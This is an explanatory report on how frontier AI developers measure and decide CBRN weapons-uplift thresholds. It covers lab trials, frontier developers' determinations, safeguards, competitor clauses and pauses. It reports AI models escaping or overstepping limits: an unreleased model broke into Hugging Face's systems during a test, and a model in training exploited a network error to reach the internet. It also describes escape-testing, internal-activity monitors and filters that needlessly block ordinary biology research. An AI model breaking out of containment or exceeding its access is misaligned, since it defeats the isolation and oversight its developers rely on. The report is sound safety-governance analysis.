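For the three core tasks together, the statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. It takes into account that the effect differs from task to task and that the same skilled people tend to succeed at several. Cubing 1.42 ignores both and would wrongly suggest that models nearly triple the chance of completing the core tasks. The 1.32 estimate is above 1 even though the model group completed the sequence slightly less often, because the calculation also uses the more favourable results from the individual tasks.

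People with models also got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, though Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter summary, reports 16 of 17. The steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so the pattern is less impressive than the counts suggest. But it is consistent with models helping people get started.

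### What the null result rules out

Very few people in either group completed the core tasks, which made it hard to detect a difference unless the benefit was large.

If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a trial with about 76 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an increase to about 22% with one. At those rates, the measured gap has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level counts the gap as significant only if it is larger than about 11 points, or 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 11 points, half of all such trials would miss it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or nearly 5 points, which brings it to between 15 and 16 points.

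The models would have had to more than triple the completion rate for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and lowers the required completion rate to about 20%. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for completion rates of 19% and 40%, and a survey of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

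The trial is still evidence against a large benefit from the models, because the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the model group. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, had set his laboratory threshold at a ten-point rise in science graduates' success over three months. The comparison is loose because his graduates would have had more training and more time than most of the trial's volunteers, but the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of a threshold like his.

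The same interval includes an effect of 6.9 points, which would be worrying because it would mean that models had doubled the number of novices who could do the work. The trial therefore offers some reassurance about the absolute number of capable people, but very little evidence about whether models meet a threshold of twofold uplift.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The obvious explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't pass on, and some of the evidence fits this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and it is probably easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from a description. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would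 have helped.

But cell growing depends heavily on practical skill, and more than half of the control group managed it without a teacher. The model group did worst, relative to the control group, on assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is in choosing the right materials before starting lab work. Models often suggested the wrong ones. People with models asked for materials sooner than the control group did, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published by Hindustan Times, quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

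In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also show that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In one example, a 2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

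The reanalysis is a good reason not to treat the 2025 null result as reassurance about 2026 models. If clumsiness had caused most of the failures, better models would have made little difference, but bad advice is a problem that developers are already fixing. The reanalysis doesn't show that people would have succeeded with better advice, because some of them would have failed at the next practical step.

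### Amazon's framework

Trials are hard to compare because each group of researchers chooses its own participants, task and definition of uplift. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, propose common criteria. They start from three requirements that appear, in different forms, in developers' policies: the users must be non-experts, the model's help must let them reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and the model must give expert-level instruction that results in "material" uplift. Uplift is material if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

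They then made each requirement measurable. For chemistry, biology and radiology, non-experts had to have taken at least one relevant university-level course but not finished a degree in the subject. For nuclear weapons, no coursework was required. Plans had to cover several stages of an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties or, for nuclear weapons, acquiring and smuggling material.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish generative uplift, the improvement when someone uses the model to write a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, the improvement when someone uses it to revise a plan they already have. To measure both, they split the participants into three groups. One planned with the model from the start, one planned without it, and one planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second.

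The distinction is useful because a model can provide one kind of help without the other. In at least one domain, the study found significant changes in opposite directions. A model might give a beginner a sound outline but make a decent plan worse with bad suggestions, or it might be poor at inventing plans but good at finding their flaws. A trial that measures only one kind of help could miss the other.

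The study collected plans from 527 participants, who used a pre-release model not named in the paper. A panel of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had the model's help. Uplift counted as material only if at least one score improved significantly, and by at least 10% of its range, in both the generative and the revisionist comparison.

| Domain | Material uplift | Model's instruction judged expert-level | Estimated chance that the plan would deliver the weapon |
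|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

The model exceeded Gupta and colleagues' 10% threshold for how often it gave expert-level instruction in all four domains, but it improved people's plans enough to meet the criteria only in the radiological domain. When people revised their chemical plans with the model, the practical organisation of the plans improved somewhat, but the science did not. Amazon responded to the radiological result by changing the model's training and content filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the criteria when retested.

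The rule for material uplift is strict enough that it could miss a dangerous model. A model that helped a lot with writing a plan but not with revising it would not show material uplift, even though an attacker who got that much help with writing would not need help with revising. In the revisionist comparison, no group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so some of any improvement could come from taking a second look.

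The estimated chances of success are experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out. They are more useful for comparing plans within a domain than as probabilities, and they can't show whether the people who wrote the plans could have carried them out. The finding that uplift was smallest in biology applies only to people who had not finished a biology degree. Anthropic's novice threshold includes people with an undergraduate science degree, who might have made better use of the same advice.

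### How far the results carry

Every trial leaves out part of the problem. Active Site gave its volunteers a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to obtain materials or set anything up, and it simplified some tasks. Both choices made the work easier than a real project. But the volunteers had at most 156 hours, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask anyone for help, whereas a determined person might spend a year on a project without those restrictions. It isn't clear how more time would affect the gap between the groups. The gap might widen if the group with models turned its lead at intermediate steps into finished tasks, or close if the group without them caught up.

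Trials also take longer than developers take to release new models. Active Site's volunteers worked mostly with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had released newer models. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models from 2026, so the best direct evidence of how much models help people is more than a year behind the models it is supposed to help judge.

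The results also depend on how well participants use the models. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an easy way to show a model what has gone wrong. The people who used the models most were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Most real novices would use a model just as badly, but a developer worries about the few who would use it well. A trial with 77 people in the model group can estimate the average benefit but shows very little about the most capable 1% of users.

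Outsiders can check some trials much more easily than others. Active Site registered its main measure in advance and published its analysis code, although its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies. Anthropic's planning trial is harder to judge because outsiders can't read the plans or the full marking scheme. Critics could spot the problem with the fivefold mark only because Anthropic published the control group's score.

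Almost all the recent trials concern novices, so they provide little evidence about the novel-threat threshold. A trial for that threshold would have to compare teams of skilled scientists working for months on a hard but harmless research problem. Such teams are expensive, and they differ so much in ability that researchers would need many of them to separate the model's effect from that of one brilliant member.

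## How a developer decides that a threshold has been reached

Laboratory trials are too slow to repeat for every release, so a developer has to use test scores, experts' impressions and trials of older models to decide whether a new model has reached a threshold.

### Who compiles, advises and decides

At Anthropic, the specialists who tested a model write up their findings, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the analysis. The write-up then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination, according to the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report covering all its released models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint board members. Under Anthropic's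 policy, the board and the trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

At OpenAI, staff compile the evidence in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. The board can review the leadership's decision.

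Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It reassesses later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk. Its tests have alert thresholds, which warn that a model may be approaching a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff judge how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed. They usually respond with safeguards, but they may move the alert threshold instead if they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level. Google can release a model that has reached the critical level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, taking into account whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public.

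Outsiders see little of the decision process until it is finished. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the public version leaves out important information and the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering that requirement, although the trust can request a review at any time. Reviewers get an almost complete version of the report and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company also shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

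Outside testers may have only a few weeks with a model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to OpenAI's latest flagship on 26 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. SecureBio still had some influence. In a test about evading the screening of DNA orders, an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. But testers only advise, and OpenAI published its own evidence, in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on the day of the release.

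### Why developers act without proof

In a precautionary determination, a developer treats a threshold as reached because it cannot rule out that the model has reached it. The reasoning is that mistaking a dangerous model for a harmless one could lead to deaths, while unneeded safeguards on a harmless model waste money and deny users some legitimate help.

Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed danger costs 50. If *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, the developer should apply the safeguards when

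*p × 50 > (1 − p) × 1*

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, the cut-off rises to about 4%, which is still far short of proof.

When Larch, the invented model, failed a good rule-out test, its estimated chance of being able to coach a novice fell from 20% to about 2.4%. That is still above the 2% cut-off, so its developer should apply the safeguards. If the test is saturated, no result from it could clear the model.

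Nobody knows precisely how much harm a false alarm or a missed danger would do. Most of the harm from a false alarm would fall on the developer and its customers, but most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on the public, so a company that considered only its own interests would wait for too much evidence before deciding that a threshold had been reached.

False alarms are still a problem. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions causes Fable 5 to switch the user to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, and it plans to make the filters more accurate. Until then, some people doing ordinary medical research will lose access to the best model.

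"Cannot rule out" became the usual finding for the novice threshold mainly because the tests that used to clear models have saturated. No better test has replaced them, because a real attack has many stages and nobody can safely test all of them together. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, says that this "end-to-end risk" is very hard to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of individual stages.

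Precaution also becomes easier once a developer has built the safeguards, because extending them to the next model takes much less work than creating them did. There is then less reason to dispute whether that model needs them. Anthropic now puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is below the threshold. It says it would place Mythos 5 above the novice threshold by default, partly because the model is stronger than earlier ones that it could not show to be below it. It also says it may analyse a crossing in less detail when the necessary safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of the safety team's time, but it means that outsiders learn less about what the models can do.

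### CBRN determinations from May 2025 to November 2026

The table lists the main published decisions. Google's entry comes from the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems.

| Date | Developer | Model | Novice threshold | Novel-threat threshold | Stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Treated as reached | Not reached | Tests could no longer rule out serious help to novices |
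| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Treated as reached | Not reached | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm |
| August 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached | No separate level | Enough technical knowledge for some stages of some CBRN scenarios |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but "much less clear" than before | Saves even experts substantial time, but has few new ideas and poor judgement |
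| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached | No more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" | Could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but does not replace rare experts |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Treated as reached | Not reached | Above most marks for High after allowing for refusals, and below all four for Critical |
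| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Reached | Not reached | Small net gains on the Critical tests, and weak at inventing new threats |

For more than a year, both Anthropic and OpenAI avoided saying that a model had definitely reached the novice threshold. In its mid-2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI was still "treating" them as High for biology and chemistry. By November, it had "determined" that the GPT-6.2 models met the High threshold, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic made a similar change. It treated Mythos 5 as having the capability in June, and judged in September that Mythos 5.1 had it.

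No laboratory trial of a 2026 model has been published, so the firmer wording is probably based on further test results and experts' reports. It may also just be a change of style, since a developer whose safeguards are already running has little reason to keep the qualification.

A developer may find that a smaller model poses less risk. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop CBRN weapons, though it was uncertain about this.

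For the novel-threat threshold, the default is the opposite. No developer in the table has treated a model as past this threshold simply because the developer could not rule it out, even though the evidence became much less reassuring in 2026.

### Mythos 5 and the novel-threat threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not reached the novel-threat threshold.

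The two statements are compatible because a model reaches Anthropic's threshold only by replacing scarce experts. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a team that already had the expertise and make it more likely to succeed, but could not replace most kinds of top expert. Mythos 5 therefore resembles Rowan, the invented model that halved the length of a weapons project already employing a leading specialist.

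Anthropic's strongest evidence on the other side came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with someone skilled in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and two of those were among the world's leading experts. The other three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs produced better plans than all three specialist pairs. Expert graders estimated that, without AI, the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days.

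Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six pairs are too few to establish it. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. Because every pair had the model, the exercise also did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

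Biologists and chemists who tried to get dangerous help from the model provided more evidence that it might have crossed the threshold. They called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said independently that it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Anthropic concluded that the model was near the threshold and might already be able to replace a top expert in a few areas.

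It gave two main reasons for judging the model to be below the threshold. First, the model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, and its designs were often needlessly complicated. Second, its judgement was poor. The model tended to accept whatever approach the user suggested, sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it, and failed to account for how errors would build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and all five plans had critical gaps.

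Anthropic also argued that models usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best scientific work out of Mythos 5 took expertise in both science and language models. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker for this threshold, because a team with millions of dollars can hire someone skilled with language models. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the model's biological designs would work, so some may have been worse than the experts thought and others better.

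One of several objections to the ruling is that Anthropic revised the threshold in May, only two weeks before publishing the ruling. There is no public evidence that the company changed the wording to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold. But a general boost to a state programme was enough to reach the older CBRN-4 level, so a model that significantly uplifts well-resourced actors would have been hard to place below it. When a company rewrites a threshold this close to a ruling, it would help if the company also published how the model would have been classified under the previous wording.

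Another objection is that the team might supply what the model lacks. Anthropic's definition puts recent PhDs on the team, and they could reject the model's bad plans and pick out its few good ideas. The best reply is that a world-leading specialist is valuable precisely because other good scientists cannot do this reliably. The answer depends on how much of the specialist's contribution is judgement rather than knowledge, which Mythos 5 has in abundance. Anthropic's plant biology exercise is relevant, but somebody would have to repeat it with many more teams and a control group to settle the question.

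An analysis on gentic.news argues that the shortage of good measurements biases these decisions towards "not crossed". If a developer requires evidence of a crossing and nobody can safely collect it, models will be classed as below the threshold for too long. The calculation above supports this concern, since with its figures a 10% chance that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold would have been more than enough to treat it as crossed. But a false alarm does more harm at this threshold, because the safeguards block advanced research as well as help for beginners. If a false alarm did 10 units of harm and a missed danger still did 50, the cut-off would be 10/60, or about 17%, and a developer with a 10% estimate could reasonably wait. That holds only if the harm from a missed danger stays the same, and new weapons could be far worse than known ones.

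Anthropic took precautions without declaring that the threshold had been crossed. It gave Fable 5 new filters for advanced biology and planned to offer the model's full biological abilities only to vetted users. But it conceded that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. Anthropic did not think that such states were prioritising these attempts. For a model past the threshold, it recommends that the industry have security good enough to make such an attempt unlikely to succeed.

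The decision looks close but defensible under the wording in force in June. The larger problem is that the wording excludes a danger Anthropic takes seriously. If a model doubles a weapons team's chance of success from 5% to 10%, the expected harm doubles even if the model has not replaced anyone.

### Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology

OpenAI handled a similar doubt about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities differently. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The GPT-5.6 models had been unable to carry out attacks of that kind from start to finish on their own.

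On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, after only a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. OpenAI tightened its security anyway and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

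The designation on 1 September made Astra OpenAI's first Critical model in any domain. OpenAI based the designation on public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. In the 25 days since the first announcement, the precautionary finding had given OpenAI a reason to protect the model while it gathered more evidence.

The question has not been resolved as quickly for biology, partly because cyberattacks are easier to test. Evaluators can give a model a well-defended practice system and see whether it breaks in. The Critical definition also concerns what the model can do by itself, so evaluators don't need to recruit volunteers and train them for months. They still have to judge whether success on practice systems would carry over to "many" real ones, but they can watch an attack succeed or fail, which nobody can do with a new pathogen.

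OpenAI has not rated any model Critical in biology. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version without safeguards. According to a passage quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the experts found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. This is relevant because OpenAI regards creative ideas as one of the main barriers at the Critical level. But the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, while the Critical definition concerns a model that enables an *expert* to develop a new threat. An expert would ask better questions and notice when an answer was promising.

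A new test covers the part of the Critical definition about a model that works alone. The model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, without guidance once it has started. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying that it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result. A low score might still be reassuring even without a threshold.

SecureBio saw mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, with no distinct jump over earlier models. In thezvi, Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is not confident that they don't. He would worry more about the biology rating if the models were not already rated Critical in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rating is partly reassuring because some protections, such as security against theft, apply to the whole model. But the filters that stop a user from getting dangerous help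 are specific to a subject, so a Critical rating in cybersecurity doesn't guarantee that the biology filters are strong enough.

### What misuse cases add

Developers can also learn from how people use models after release. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse it had found between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, five of the cases involved work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists. Anthropic banned their accounts but did not name them, and said it could not assert that they intended harm.

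ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous but could also lead to better vaccines. Someone planning an attack would not normally apply for a public grant, so the case is probably better evidence of how hard it is to separate legitimate research from dangerous research than of terrorism.

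Anthropic said that the cases are evidence of what the models can do, but not of whether anyone would use that ability to develop a weapon. They provide less evidence about its most capable models, because none of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos. Five cases are also weak evidence of how common such use is, especially since Anthropic chose the most notable of those its monitoring had caught.

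The cases are still relevant to the novel-threat threshold, which concerns skilled users like these. A laboratory trial with beginners doesn't show whether a working scientist will take a model's advice on a difficult project, and these scientists were at least trying to use Claude for theirs. If Anthropic followed up such cases and recorded how much the model's help advanced the work, it would have some of the evidence it lacked when it ruled on Mythos 5.

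In the same report, Anthropic said that two of its older models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both from 2025), had been "well below" the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It had therefore aimed their safeguards mainly at novices. For its current models, it said the evidence was no longer certain and it could not give the same assurance.

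## What a crossed threshold obliges a developer to do

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the safeguards for the novice threshold in place on their most capable models. The safeguards for the novel-threat threshold are still mostly planned, because neither company has declared that a model has reached it in biology. Both sets of safeguards come from voluntary policies, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reserve the right to do less if their competitors do less.

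### Safeguards at each threshold

In October 2024, Anthropic outlined four layers of protection against misuse. Access controls let the company adjust its filters for vetted customers, such as a laboratory with a good reason to ask about dangerous pathogens. Classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to recognise harmful content, check requests and answers in real time. Slower classifiers then examine the answers in more detail. For this layer, Anthropic could scan everything with a model that is cheap to run and use a stronger one on anything suspicious. In the last layer, staff look for new jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) and retrain the filters to block them.

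Anthropic planned to protect the weights by requiring several people to approve access, granting that access only temporarily, and planting fake weights that would expose an intruder. It called these plans non-binding, but its current policy commits it to keeping protections at least as strong as its existing ones.

OpenAI requires security controls for any model that reaches High capability in biology, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff describe these in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads this report alongside the Capabilities Report and assesses the remaining risk before advising on release.

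| | Novice threshold | Novel-threat threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's requirements | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic's own plan | Filters, vetted access, monitoring and protection of weights | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of request, plus advice to governments on the most worrying threats |
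| Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry | A strong argument that the model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-funded, well-staffed attackers |

None of these entries specifies how well the safeguards have to work. At High, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard could apply to any dangerous ability at any level, so outsiders have nothing to check. Anthropic's wording is a little better because it names the attackers the safeguards have to stop, but someone still has to decide what counts as a strong argument.

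Anthropic also narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard to a model. The standard no longer requires protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from novices arises when many users get an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on every question is more likely than theft to cause this. This reasoning is consistent with its threat model, but a thief could put the weights online, and then any number of novices could use them. The timing also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company corrected a mistake in the standard or lowered it to a level it could meet.

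At the novel-threat threshold, the attackers have more money and skill, so model theft becomes a bigger concern. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at its Critical level because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. However, its 2025 framework left most of the response to Critical models unspecified.

Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models past the novel-threat threshold with security roughly at level 4 of RAND's five-level scale, a level meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic does not commit to this in its own plan. It says it expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the novice threshold, but it makes no similar statement about the novel-threat threshold.

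### Competitor clauses and the end of Anthropic's pause commitment

METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of developers' policies. Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in version 3 of its policy, in February 2026. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

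Anthropic gives a collective-action argument for the change. The public is exposed to the combined risk from every developer's models. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose the filters on Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, stop 95% of attackers, and those on an equally capable rival stop only 50%. If an attacker tries both models and the two chances are independent, the attacker gets help from at least one model 52.5% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.5). If Larch's developer withdraws its model, the figure falls only to 50%. If the rival instead adopts filters as good as Larch's, it falls to about 10%. In this example, a common standard reduces the risk far more than a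 pause by one careful company.

But the example doesn't support relaxing Larch's safeguards. If its developer responds to the rival by weakening Larch's filters until they stop only 60% of attackers, an attacker gets help 70% of the time, even though Larch is still the safer model.

This matters for OpenAI's right to adjust its requirements after a rival's release. To use that right, OpenAI has to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that confirms this. Larch's weakened filters would meet that condition. They should fail the other condition, that the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, but OpenAI judges whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* doubts that the company would keep its safeguards above a rival's, but still prefers a clause that requires a public admission to no clause at all. Google's comparison with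 models that are already public gives it similar discretion.

Anthropic still commits to delaying a model in two cases. The first is if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Like the requirement for an external review, both commitments depend on the threshold for automating AI research, so crossing the biological thresholds does not trigger them.

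The conditions also make the promise least binding when companies are nearly level, because none of them then has a significant lead, even though that is when they are under the greatest pressure to cut corners. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the leading US companies as often only a few months apart. If so, Anthropic may rarely be far enough ahead for the first commitment to apply. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor's safeguards, which a competitor may not want to supply.

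Other critics object to the strategy behind the policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that by competing at the frontier to set a good example, Anthropic encourages other companies to race too. He also thinks the example is still far from adequate.

The best defence of the change is that an unconditional promise does little good if a company will rewrite it once it becomes too hard to keep. Anthropic's policy no longer commits it to pausing, but the company can still choose when to pause and for how long. In late 2026, it postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to improve its protection of model weights and its work on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and it moved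 more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

### OpenAI's pauses and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's largest response to a crossed threshold so far was in cybersecurity, and it began with a partial pause in work on its Astra model on 7 August 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that day that he hoped general release would not be delayed too long (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes the pause as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development because of security concerns.

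Eleven days later, OpenAI went further. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

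OpenAI also began requiring a new kind of monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Classifiers continuously monitor each model's internal activity and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, which requires roughly 20% more computing power. OpenAI had not used this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do.

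Underestimating a model's abilities is a serious problem for any policy built on thresholds. If a developer adds its strongest safeguards only after recognising a dangerous ability, a model with an ability it missed will not have them. The same could happen in biology, where the tests for the novel-threat threshold are much weaker than those for hacking.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

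OpenAI does not appear to have released its rewritten framework. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, 16 November) describes the Preparedness Framework as still in use and mentions no new version. OpenAI published some of its new thinking separately in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to turn the new practices into rules.

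By then OpenAI had paused again. On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

In November, OpenAI described its safeguards at each stage of a model's development. During research, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it relies most on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape, to check that the isolation works. Once employees use a model for practical work, it can access more systems, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into those systems. OpenAI monitors every internal use that involves tools, and IT之家 reports that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

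Some of these measures would also help with a model rated Critical in biology, because a model that is hard to reach during training should also be harder to steal. But most of them protect against a model that acts on its own. Keeping a model off the internet during training would not stop it from helping a weapons team after its release, so OpenAI would still need filters and vetting.

The pauses have led OpenAI to a position close to Anthropic's. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other developers were applying comparable standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now propose common standards that would require a company to show it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set limit. They want to base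 the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests.

Perplexity would be a poor way to set CBRN thresholds, because two models could predict ordinary text equally well even if only one had learned much about dangerous biology. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

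### What the law makes enforceable

The laws now in place mostly require developers to write a framework and follow it. California's SB 53 requires this of large frontier developers, including for models they use only internally. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do this under the law is by giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Developers must explain how they set thresholds for such risks, but the law does not specify what those thresholds should be.

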